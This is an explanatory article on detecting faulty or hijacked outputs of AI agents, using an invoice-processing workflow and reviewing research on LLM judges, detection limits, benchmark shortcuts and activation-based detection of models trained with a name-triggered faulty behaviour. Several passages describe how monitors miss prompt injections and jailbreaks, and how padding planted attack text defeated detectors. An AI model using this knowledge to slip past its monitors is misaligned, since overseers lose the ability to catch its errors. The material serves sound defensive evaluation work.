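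The clerk may also stop paying attention. Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of control rooms in places like power stations and paper mills, since nobody had done such experiments in computer security. At a precision of 1%, a clerk could approve every flagged record without looking and be right 99% of the time.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms, but it avoids the dilemma only when the evidence is strong enough. At this base rate, it would often flag nothing.

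### Two-stage review

The usual compromise is to run a statistical check that needs little compute on every record, then have a language model or a person examine only the cases it flags as unusual. A language model can read the invoice, the payment terms and the supplier's recent emails, which would take a lot of compute for 10,000 records a day but not for 90.

In Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which is in private preview as of September 2026, statistical models and small machine-learning models scan the logs for outliers, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. A reasoning layer then examines the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation. Where necessary, a further layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The default detectors look for listed threats, such as tool misuse and runaway use of computing resources, so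 the system also uses prior ideas of what can go wrong.

Help Net Security gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has returned the whole catalogue. No single request causes an error or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive, and the reasoning layer identifies systematic copying of the catalogue. The system reports this as critical, with a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

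That verdict might still be wrong, because an employee preparing an annual stocktake could make the same requests. Most of the flagged sessions at Snowflake were likewise authorized work. If only one session in 10,000 involved such copying, a 95% probability would require evidence about 190,000 times more likely in a session with copying than in a normal one. An operator can test these probabilities by collecting 100 findings rated at 95% and checking whether about 95 of them are real. Google Cloud's overview gives no false-positive rate or recall.

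For the invoice segment, suppose a language-model judge passes on 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. The daily averages are then:

| | Bad records | Normal records | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 1 | 9,999 | |
| Flagged by the statistical pass | 0.89 | 89 | 1% |
| Passed on by the judge | 0.80 | 4.4 | 15% |

Recall falls from about 89% to 80%, which means one more missed record about every eleven days. But the clerk gets five alarms a day instead of 90, and checking each for five minutes takes less than half an hour in total. If the judge reviewed all 10,000 records without the statistical pass, at the same error rates, it would raise about 500 false alarms a day and have a precision of only 0.2%.

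### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 15% is correct only if the judge's rates hold for *flagged* records. An operator who measures those rates on a random sample of bad and normal records has to assume that the two stages err independently, meaning that within each group, a flag from the statistical pass makes the judge no more likely to object.

This is probably too optimistic for normal records, because the statistical pass selects the strangest ones, such as a first credit note or an invoice in Polish, and a judge may find them strange too. If the judge passes on 30% of these false alarms instead of 5%, the clerk gets about 27 a day, and precision is only 3%.

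The operator can calculate limits on the combined rates without knowing how the two stages' errors are related. If the statistical pass flags 0.89% of all normal records and the judge would object to 5% of them, both could flag anywhere from zero to 0.89%. False alarms could therefore disappear or stay at 89 a day. The range for bad records is proportionally much narrower. If one stage catches 89.4% and the other 90%, both catch between 79.4% and 89.4%. Recall is therefore fairly predictable, but the improvement in precision depends almost entirely on how often the stages raise the same false alarms.

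Giving the judge different evidence makes this less likely. A judge that receives only the record and its anomaly score has little reason to disagree with the statistical pass, but if it can look up the supplier's new bank account in the register, it may be able to explain why the record is unusual. Leaving the anomaly score out of the prompt also helps keep the judge from deferring to it.

Independence can also fail when the judge is a person. If 99 of every 100 alarms are false, the clerk gets used to approving flagged records and may approve the bad one too. Axelsson mentions old advice for burglars to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. A clerk's recall may therefore be lower in practice than in a test where half of the records are bad.

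The safest approach is to measure the judge on the alarms it receives. At 89 false alarms a day, a week's worth is enough to estimate what share of them the judge passes on, to within about two percentage points. Its recall takes much longer to measure, because the statistical pass catches less than one bad record a day. Measuring recall also requires someone to check a sample of the alarms that the judge dismissed, since the clerk would otherwise never find a bad record among them.

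A judge can also fail to give a verdict, for example because it times out or returns text the system can't parse. Counting these cases as normal would lower recall without anyone noticing. Snowflake records them as failures and retries them where possible. Its reviewers also have to give a reason for every decision.

### Acting on an alarm

Google's detector works outside the live process, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but the agent may already have acted by the time a finding arrives. An application can use the finding's severity and probability to block later tool calls. Payments are easier to protect because many invoices aren't due for weeks, so the workflow can hold a flagged record until someone checks it.

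Each alarm should go to someone who can deal with its cause, which won't always be the clerk. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends writing investigation steps for each type of anomaly and sending alerts to the team that owns the agent. In the invoice workflow, a changed bank account would go to someone who can call the supplier on a known number. A sudden rise in alarms across hundreds of suppliers would go to the engineers, because the cause may be a fault in the scanning service that the clerk can't fix by checking invoices one at a time.

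## Which bad outputs go unflagged?

Suppose a paper supplier's invoice totals €1,530.40, but the segment reads a smudged 3 as an 8 and records €1,580.40. The format and bank account are right, and the supplier often bills about that much. Next month, a genuine invoice for €1,580.40 could correctly produce a record with the same total. If the audit model receives only the record, it can't tell the two cases apart, however well it computes the score.

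### The limit for any detector

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of whatever the detector receives when an output is normal, and $P_1$ the distribution when it is bad. Their total variation distance is again the largest difference in the probability of any set of outputs $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sup_A |P_1(A) - P_0(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\int |p_1(x) - p_0(x)|\,dx$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper about software that tries to identify machine-written essays, uses this distance to limit what any detector can do, and the same argument works for payment records. Let $\phi(x)$ be the probability that the detector flags $x$. Recall $r$ is the average of $\phi$ over bad outputs, and the false-positive rate $f$ is its average over normal ones, so

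$$r - f = \int \phi(x)\,\bigl(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\bigr)\,dx \;\le\; \int_{p_1 > p_0} \bigl(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\bigr)\,dx = \mathrm{TV}$$

The inequality holds because $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. The integral is therefore largest when the detector always flags outputs that are more probable among bad ones and never flags the rest. The false-negative rate is $1 - r$, which gives

$$f + (1 - r) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

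Suppose 90% of bad outputs have exactly the same distribution as normal ones, and the other 10% are unlike any normal output. The total variation distance is then 0.1, so recall at a 1% false-positive rate can't exceed 11%. The exact limit is slightly lower. A perfect detector flags all of the strange 10%, but it flags the look-alikes only as often as it flags normal outputs:

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 10.9\%$$

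If there were 100 bad records a day, the operator would catch at most about 11 of them. Allowing 990 false alarms a day instead of 99 would raise that limit only to 19.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an upper bound of $\frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$ on the AUROC of any detector, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For a distance of 0.1, the bound is 0.595. Only some pairs of distributions reach it, and in the example above the best detector has an AUROC of 0.55.

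Whole batches are easier to tell apart than single outputs. If the distance for one output is $\delta$ and the outputs are independent, the same paper shows that the distance for batches of $n$ is at least $1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, about 740 outputs guarantee a distance of 0.95. Batching therefore helps when a fault affects every output, for example after a bad update. If only 1% of the outputs are bad, the distance per output falls to 0.001, and the same guarantee takes 7.4 million outputs, or two years of invoices. An alarm for the batch also wouldn't identify which records are bad.

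### Missing evidence, old errors and strict thresholds

The limit depends on what the detector receives, which is usually much less than the whole output. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the inequality to monitors of AI agents, which typically receive only selected variables, counters and relationships. If these have the same distribution in healthy and failing runs, no detector that uses only them can separate the two. For instance, an audit model might check only the length of a bank account number. The total variation distance between correct accounts and wrong accounts of the right length is then zero, although the full record might have made the error obvious.

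Errors in the history cause misses even when the evidence is there, as with the missing early-payment discount. A strict threshold also lowers recall, as it did for GPT-4o in the phishing test by Bista and colleagues. Suppose normal scores follow a normal distribution and bad outputs score two standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. The AUROC is 0.92, but recall is only 37% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the clerk complains and the operator reduces false alarms from 100 a day to 10, a rate of 0.1%, recall falls to 14%.

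### Can a detector learn from normal outputs alone?

The best detector in the proof flags an output when it is more common among bad outputs than among normal ones. One-class learning gives the operator no examples of bad outputs to compare with. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when training on normal data can be enough anyway. In their theory, a bad output is simply one that comes from some other distribution. For a detection rule $h$, they define the risk

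$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is the base rate. If every mistake costs 1, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the false-positive rate and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the false-negative rate. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm gets ever closer to the lowest risk in its family of rules as the number of normal examples grows. It has to do this at the same guaranteed speed for every pair of normal and bad distributions that might occur, without knowing the base rate.

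If normal and bad outputs can have any pair of distributions, including pairs that overlap, detection isn't learnable for any family with more than one flagging rule. The best rule depends on the base rate of bad outputs, which can't be determined from a log of normal outputs. For example, a total of €1,580.40 can be right or wrong, so the best rule passes it when nearly all outputs are normal and flags it when nearly all are bad. A similar theorem holds for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but different kinds of bad output can require different rankings.

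Suppose instead that no output can be both normal and bad. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable across all such pairs under three assumptions:

- For every possible output, some rule in the family flags it.
- The family has a finite *VC dimension*, which limits how many outputs its rules can label in every possible combination. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet this condition.
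- There is no upper limit on how many different outputs a rule in the family can accept as normal.

The log of normal outputs always has gaps, and an output that falls into one could be a rare valid case or an error.

Their positive results need stronger conditions. One applies to one-class learning when the number of possible outputs is finite and normal and anomalous outputs don't overlap. It also assumes that the family of detection rules includes one that accepts everything and, for each possible output, at least one that flags it. Under these conditions, detection is learnable exactly when the family contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything. Payment records have a limited length, so their number is finite, but there are about a million possible totals below €10,000. An algorithm could satisfy the theorem by memorizing the normal records and flagging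 everything else, but it would be useless until it had seen nearly all the normal records.

Fang and colleagues also consider a bounded space of outputs with only finitely many possible normal distributions. Here the requirement is that, for each normal distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest possible false-positive and false-negative rates for every kind of bad output that might occur with that distribution. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

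Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and bad outputs doesn't guarantee learnability, but a known minimum distance between them does. Given that distance, their algorithm accepts an output only if it lies within the distance of a normal example, because it then can't be bad. This nearest-neighbour rule never accepts a bad output, but it raises many false alarms until the log is large. Without a minimum distance, detection is still learnable if normal and bad outputs don't overlap and at least one of the two has a sufficiently smooth density.

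These theorems all concern the worst case, so they don't show that a detector will fail on a particular segment. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data are better behaved. For the invoice operator, the results are most useful for choosing what to measure. There is no gap between right and wrong values of the recorded total, but the difference between the recorded total and the invoice total is zero when the segment copies correctly and at least one cent when it doesn't.

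### Runs that resemble normal ones

Skynet, the graph-based detector, missed 86 of the 497 anomalous runs in ATBench. Zhang and colleagues break down its recall by the source of the anomaly, at a false-positive rate of 0.89%:

| Source | Runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool execution | 25 | 100% |
| Direct prompt injection (planted instructions in the user's message) | 39 | 94.9% |
| Planted instructions in a tool's description | 52 | 90.4% |
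| Corrupted tool feedback | 44 | 88.6% |
| Jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training) | 61 | 85.2% |
| Unreliable information or misinformation | 64 | 81.3% |
| The agent's own failures | 135 | 75.6% |
| Indirect prompt injection (planted instructions in material the agent reads) | 77 | 74.0% |

The last two rows account for 53 of the 86 misses. Zhang and colleagues say these runs were missed because they most closely resemble benign ones, and they recommend additional checks on content. Their explanation is plausible because Skynet's graphs leave out the text. But on AgentErrorBench, Skynet caught every run in all 17 failure categories, including 13 hallucinations. An agent's own failures can therefore be easy or hard to detect, depending on how they change the shape of the run.

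More generally, an audit model of this kind would not flag a system that was able to match the baseline.

OAT, which looks for the faulty steps in a failed run, can also miss the cause. In one of three OAT failures that Yeh and colleagues describe, an agent had to find a crime record in a local file and failed at step 1 to identify the right tool. OAT didn't give that step a high score, probably because agents in successful runs sometimes say that no tool is available before finding another way. It instead gave a very high score to step 11, where the agent said it couldn't access the file.

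In another run, an agent spent steps 5 to 15 paging through a project's proposed code changes, then wrongly concluded that it could not find the one it wanted. The scores rose during the search, but OAT didn't flag the wrong conclusion. In the third, a search returned an irrelevant paper, and at step 5 the agent decided to continue with two cryptocurrencies it had picked itself. OAT flagged the faulty code at step 6, but step 5's score fell just below the threshold. An operator who repaired only the flagged step would leave the original mistake in place.

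Yeh and colleagues compared OAT's earliest flag with the marked error in each Who&When run. The flag came before the error in 68% of cases and after it in 32%. They interpret this as OAT finding the origin of a failure about twice as often as its later symptoms. But with the same threshold, OAT flagged the marked step itself in only 33% of runs, so many of the early flags were probably false alarms. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a step can cause a failure without looking anomalous.

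### Giving the audit model more evidence

The simplest remedy is to compare the output with the input. Suppose that of the 90 bad records a day that look normal on their own, 80 contradict the invoice. Checking records against invoices would then leave only 10% of bad outputs indistinguishable from normal ones, and the limit on recall at a 1% false-positive rate would rise from 10.9% to 90.1%. The audit model also has to be able to detect the contradiction. An embedding of the invoice and the record together may hardly change when one digit does, whereas a direct comparison of the two totals would detect the difference.

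This comparison fails if the audit model uses the same misreading of the scan, because both totals are then €1,580.40. It also fails for a forged invoice, because the segment can copy every field correctly.

Outside records can help in both cases. A purchase order may show the agreed price, the supplier register the known bank account, and the contract the discount. *Blind to What They Can Fix* points out that the limit depends on everything the monitor receives, including reference records, so each useful record can raise it. But the record has to be independent. If the purchasing system took its price from the same misread scan, agreement between the two figures proves little. An outdated register also causes false alarms when a supplier really has changed banks. Some claims in the note, such as what a supplier promised by phone, may have no record to check against.

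### Auditing unflagged outputs

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs can reveal new kinds of error, and it also gives an estimate of recall. Let $C$ be the number of flagged outputs that reviewers confirmed as bad, and $U$ the number of unflagged outputs. If the auditor checks $m$ of these at random and finds $k$ bad ones, the estimated number of misses $\hat M$ and the estimated recall $\hat r$ are

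$$\hat M = U\,\frac{k}{m}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{C}{C + \hat M}$$

In the earlier example, the audit model catches 60 of 100 bad records a day, and a review of 50 unflagged records a day finds about six errors a month. With $C$ at 1,800, $U$ at about 295,000 and $m$ at 1,500, the estimate is about 1,180 misses and a recall of 60%. Because this estimate is based on only six errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from 41% to 81%. Narrowing it to between 55% and 65% would require finding about 100 errors, which means reviewing about 25,000 unflagged records. At five minutes each, that would take about 2,100 hours.

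An audit of this size provides almost no information about rare errors. If one record in 10,000 is bad and the audit model catches 27 a month, 1,500 audited records will most likely contain no errors. Finding none in $m$ records gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/m$ on the share that are bad, or 0.2% here. At that limit, the model would miss nearly 600 bad records a month, so recall could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

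The operator can learn more from the same effort by auditing some records more often, such as large payments or scores just below the threshold. Each error found then counts as $1/q$ errors, where $q$ is the record's probability of being audited, so an error among records audited at a rate of 2% counts as 50. Every unflagged record needs some chance of selection, because the errors that matter most for the estimate may have ordinary scores.

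The estimate of recall also depends on how many errors the clerk finds. If the clerk overlooks a quarter of the errors in the sample, the expected estimate rises from 60% to about 67%. The clerk should work from the original invoice and the outside records, because someone who sees only the audit model's evidence is likely to miss the same errors as the model.

### Reading internal activations

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses a model's *activations*, internal numbers that include the hidden states used by OAT, to score how the model produced an output. Two identical payment records could then get different scores, for example if the segment copied the total in one case and guessed it in the other. Activations can contain information that the output lacks, so the limit for outputs doesn't apply. But the activations have to come from the segment's own model. Another model's activations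 for the same invoice and record depend only on that text, so they can't raise the limit that applies to the text.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models deliberately given a fault. They trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, city populations and other subjects. The models were trained to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from an "Alice" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from a "Bob" group.

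Johnston and colleagues fitted detectors to activations from Alice prompts only, using the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the names. They then tested how well each detector separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts, using the hardest quarter of the questions and different names.

The Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Some other detectors could also use the unlabelled test data, and the best of these reached 0.936 and 0.791. The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are AUROCs averaged over the detectors:

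| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned the faulty behavior on the last two tasks, so there was something to detect despite the low scores. In the population task, the correct answers also switched from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones, which may have made detection harder, although Mistral's detectors did well there.

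Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the same correct answer as Alice. On those questions, the Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 0.828 for Mistral, compared with 0.790 where they disagree. So the detector didn't need a visible error, which is the main attraction of the method. But an operator would count an alarm about a correct answer as false. The detector may also have responded partly to the names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with 32, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular addition.

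Trying more detectors helped little, because they tended to fail on the same tasks. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and of a score based on neighbouring points had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors that measured how much each part of the network affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the others brought no improvement.

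Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, and they consider the method potentially useful only where the stakes are low. Their models also had two distinct ways of answering, but an ordinary mistake may not involve such a difference. If the segment processes a smudged 3 the same way it processes a clear 8, its activations may hardly differ between the two.

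## How far can published detection rates be trusted?

A detector can do well in a test without recognising errors. Suppose the invoice operator tests the audit model on 1,000 normal records from November and 1,000 bad ones that clerks collected in spring, when the segment still wrote dates in another format. A detector that checks only the date format would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But it would catch no bad records in November's live traffic, where every record has the new format.

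Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. It is rarely as easy to notice as a date format, and a learned detector does not show which cues it uses. A published detection rate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers built the test data.

### Tasks shared between training and test

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much one shortcut can add to a detector's score. The study covers sessions where AI agents used tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks, such as managing files or searching the web. The attacker changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. All the detectors were supervised (trained on labelled attacks), so none of the results is a detection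 rate for a one-class baseline.

Some detectors received only metadata: the name of each tool, a numerical fingerprint of what the agent sent it, and the length of the response. Others received the content, as embeddings of the text sent and returned. Zavrak split the sessions into training and test data in two ways, either at random or by task, so that no test task appeared in training. These are the AUROCs:

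| Features | Random split, shared tasks | New tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

There are about 55 sessions per task, so a random split puts sessions from nearly every task in both the training and test sets. Zavrak concludes that the metadata detector had memorized which tools went with which task instead of learning what an attack looks like. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the 0.640 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106, and the paper gives the same figure for two different kinds of graph network. The smaller drop for content features is better established, since those results varied much less between runs.

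Simpler methods beat the graph networks. Zavrak took the average and maximum of the embeddings in each session and gave them to two *tree ensembles*, which combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees. On new tasks they reached AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.974, compared with 0.917 for the best graph network. At their default thresholds, one ensemble flagged 7.1% of normal sessions and the other 19.1%, even though their AUROCs were almost equal. Even the lower rate would mean about 700 false alarms a day in the invoice segment.

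Splitting the data by task does not remove other shortcuts. Eight language models produced the normal sessions, but only one of them, GLM-4-Flash, produced the attacked ones, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify GLM-4-Flash among the normal sessions, but acknowledges that the embeddings might. The dataset has too few normal sessions from GLM-4-Flash to repeat the test using only that model's sessions.

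The average also hides poor detection of one type of attack. In one run, a graph network caught 87% of attacks that changed both sides of the exchange, which made up most of the test, but only 37% of the 57 attacks that changed just what the agent sent. Replacing a single file path or identifier barely changes an embedding. This matters for invoices because a misread digit in a payment record is a similar kind of change.

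Zavrak also tried training a network first on normal sessions and then on labelled attacks. With a tenth of the labels, this network did worse than one trained only on the labels, reaching an AUROC of 0.686 compared with 0.800.

### Skynet's normal and anomalous runs

Skynet, the graph-based detector, had a recall of 89.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.89%, but all of its normal runs came from one collection, ETO, and all of its anomalies came from three other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues point out that independently released datasets can't have been designed to suit one another, which is a real advantage. But because every run from outside ETO was anomalous, a detector that recognised only the source of a run would have had a perfect score.

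For the graph-based detectors they compared with Skynet, the researchers removed the raw text and adjusted for the number of steps and arrows, so that neither wording nor size could reveal a run's source. But they kept the tool names, which Skynet's content network also uses. According to Zavrak, ATBench involves 2,084 different tools, whereas ETO's runs come from three simulated environments. A run with a tool that was absent from training will look unusual even if nothing went wrong.

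ATBench includes 503 safe runs that could serve as the missing control, but Zhang and colleagues report results only for the 497 unsafe ones. If Skynet flagged about 1% of the safe runs, its 82.7% recall on the unsafe runs would be strong evidence that it detects attacks and failures. A rate of 80% would suggest that it was mostly detecting differences between ATBench and its training data. A one-class detector would be right to flag some safe runs, because new tools are outside its baseline. A fairer test would therefore add some safe ATBench runs to the training data and score the rest.

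With safe and unsafe ATBench runs in both training and test data, Zavrak's best detector had an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61% of the unsafe runs and flagged 21% of the safe ones, even though it had labelled examples to learn from. Skynet has none, so it would be surprising if it could catch 83% at a false-positive rate below 1% in such a test. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the detectors use different features and Skynet evidently doesn't flag everything from ATBench.

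The false-positive rate is also imprecise because it rests on only 5 alarms in 562 normal runs. With counts this small, comparisons between versions of the method are even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues report that leaving out the altered training copies raised the rate by about half, from 0.71% to 1.07%, but that is an increase from 4 alarms to 6.

### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of Skynet, Trajectory Guard and Zavrak's detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation. No evaluation varied its share, and six reported no test on a second benchmark or source.

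They then ran the missing tests themselves, on two benchmarks of agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains, such as banking and medicine. The AgentDojo data consisted of 2,294 hijacked and 392 normal runs, recorded from five commercial models. They trained supervised detectors, like Zavrak's, and set each threshold beforehand to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

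On AgentDrift, a logistic regression that used tool counts and general features of the agent's behavior had an AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. This is mostly because attacks are rare, but the kind of normal run also mattered. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary normal runs and 38.7% of *hard negatives*, harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its precision at that attack rate was 11.7% with only ordinary runs as negatives and 3.9% with only hard ones. An invoice test that left out credit notes and first-time suppliers would overstate precision in the same way.

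To simulate new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some or all tools at test time:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behavior only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

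The recurrent network is clearly the best detector when every tool is known, but the ranking reverses completely when none are, making it the worst. Each of the two detectors that use tool names had already lost its advantage over the next simpler one when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools.

The network did poorly largely because the placeholder for an unknown tool never occurred in training. When the researchers replaced one in five tool names with the placeholder during training, the AUROC when no tools were known rose to 0.794, and the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. An operator whose audit model uses supplier names could likewise replace some of them with a placeholder during training, so that the model learns to handle unknown suppliers.

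Testing on new tasks made little difference in AgentDrift, unlike in RAS-Eval. A logistic regression on tool counts alone had an AUROC of 0.777 on familiar tasks and 0.788 on new ones, probably because all tasks within an AgentDrift domain share the same tools. Holding out tasks is therefore a demanding test only if the new tasks differ in the features the detector uses.

### Detectors that learned the benchmark

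Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on AgentDrift were no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 1.00 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. The most extreme case was a simple method that counts words and pairs of words, which scored 0.999 within AgentDrift, 0.996 within AgentDojo and 0.520 when trained on one and tested on the other.

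The wording of the benchmarks explains these results. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of normal runs and only 5% of attacked ones, because the generator used a different template for each category. Removing all digits hardly changed the AUROC, which means that many other words also distinguished the categories. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run. Searching for those phrases, without any learning, gave an AUROC of 0.998.

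Detectors that ignored the wording also relied on a shortcut, the length of the text that tools returned. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attacked AgentDrift run reduced the logistic regression's recall from 77% to 3% and the recurrent network's from 68% to zero. The attacker writes the planted text and could lengthen it, although the researchers didn't test whether the longer attacks would still work on the agent.

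AlignmentCheck, a detector that was not trained on either benchmark, did transfer between them. It is a prompt released by Meta that has a language model judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these figures may be optimistic. The false-positive rate varied much more between benchmarks than the AUROC did. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of normal runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift.

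The study tests transfer between one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and the researchers already knew roughly how most of the analyses would turn out when they ran the final versions. An invoice operator would train a new audit model on their own log, so the failure to transfer matters less to them than the reversed rankings do. The method with the best published score may be the one that best exploits that benchmark's shortcuts.

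### Errors from the same system

MAADBench, the benchmark of escape-room puzzles, avoids the problem of different sources. Its correct and incorrect actions come from the same language models working on the same kinds of puzzle. Ma and colleagues tested detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong. The best AUROC depended heavily on what the detector had learned from:

| Training information | Best detector | AUROC |
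|---|---|---|
| None | A small language model with a prompt | 0.596 |
| Normal actions only | A graph autoencoder | 0.702 |
| Normal actions and a few labelled errors | A variant of Deep SVDD | 0.803 |
| All labels | A tree ensemble | 0.878 |

Most one-class detectors did worse than the graph autoencoder. The one-class SVM reached 0.600, Deep SVDD 0.592 and an ordinary autoencoder 0.511. All detectors together averaged an AUROC of 0.51 on errors in choosing which puzzle to solve next, a choice that requires planning several steps ahead. This test is probably the closest of those discussed here to an operator's situation, and its one-class results are far below Skynet's.

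Even so, some of its figures may be too high. The researchers divided the data at random by action, so steps from one run could end up in both training and test data. For many detectors, the features of an action also included an embedding of everything the agents had written up to that point. A detector trained on labelled data could learn to recognise a run that had gone wrong and flag its other steps. One-class detectors have less to gain from this, so the benefit of labels may be smaller than it appears in the table.

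Ma and colleagues also set each threshold so that the number of flagged test actions equalled the number of errors, which an operator doesn't know in advance. This choice affects recall but not AUROC.

### What AUROC leaves out

At that threshold, the published figures imply that the graph autoencoder caught 27% of the errors and flagged about 16% of the correct actions. The one-class SVM caught 29% and flagged about 15%. It was slightly better on both measures, although its AUROC was 0.10 lower.

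This can happen because AUROC averages recall over every possible false-positive rate. If $r(f)$ is the recall at a false-positive rate of $f$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df$$

AUROC is a detector's average true-positive rate across all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. False-positive rates up to 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector could have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%.

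Two hypothetical audit models both have an AUROC of 0.90 on a day with 100 bad records and 9,900 normal ones. Model A scores 80 of the bad records higher than any normal record but can't distinguish the other 20 from normal ones. Model B gives all 100 bad records the same score, which is higher than the scores of 90% of the normal records and lower than the rest.

| | AUROC | Caught with 99 false alarms | Caught with 990 false alarms |
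|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 80 | 82 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0 | 100 |

An operator who can handle only a hundred false alarms a day should choose A, and B would be useless to them. If a language-model judge can screen 1,100 records a day, B is the better first stage, because it flags all 100 bad records and raises 990 false alarms, for a total of 1,090. AUROC gives no reason to prefer either. Recall at a stated low false-positive rate, with a threshold chosen without the test data, is much more informative.

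### A sound test for one segment

The invoice operator can avoid most of these problems by testing on their own records. They should finalize the audit model, its features and its threshold before looking at the test data, which should come from a later month than the training and calibration data. They should also keep all invoices from a few dozen suppliers out of training and report results separately for familiar and new suppliers. If recall is much lower for the new suppliers, the audit model may have memorized individual suppliers.

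The bad records have to come from the same segment, version and weeks as the normal ones. Random reviews and complaints from suppliers can provide some of them. Errors that the audit model itself flagged can't be the only source, because its recall on those would be 100% by construction.

There will usually be too few real errors, so the operator can also plant some by swapping digits or changing bank accounts in correct records. The editing may leave traces that the audit model can use as a shortcut, for example if the editing program drops a trailing zero from every amount. To check, the operator can pass some correct records through the same program without changing their content. If their scores rise, the audit model is reacting to the editing. Abbasi and colleagues recommend two further checks: running a simple word-counting detector to see how easily surface content separates the classes,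 and changing cues such as length to see whether the scores change too.

The test data don't need a realistic share of bad records. The operator can measure recall on a set of only errors and the false-positive rate on a month of ordinary traffic, then calculate precision for the base rates they consider plausible. But the ordinary traffic has to include its usual share of credit notes, new suppliers and other awkward cases, since these cause many of the false alarms.

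The false-positive rate takes fairly little work to measure. Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 normal records if they are independent. A clerk needs to check only the flagged records, because a few unnoticed errors among the rest barely change the result. Recall takes far more work to measure, because estimating a recall of 60% to within ten percentage points requires about 92 errors, and random reviews find very few. The operator would therefore rely mainly on planted errors and use a smaller number of real ones to check whether the planted ones are too easy to detect.

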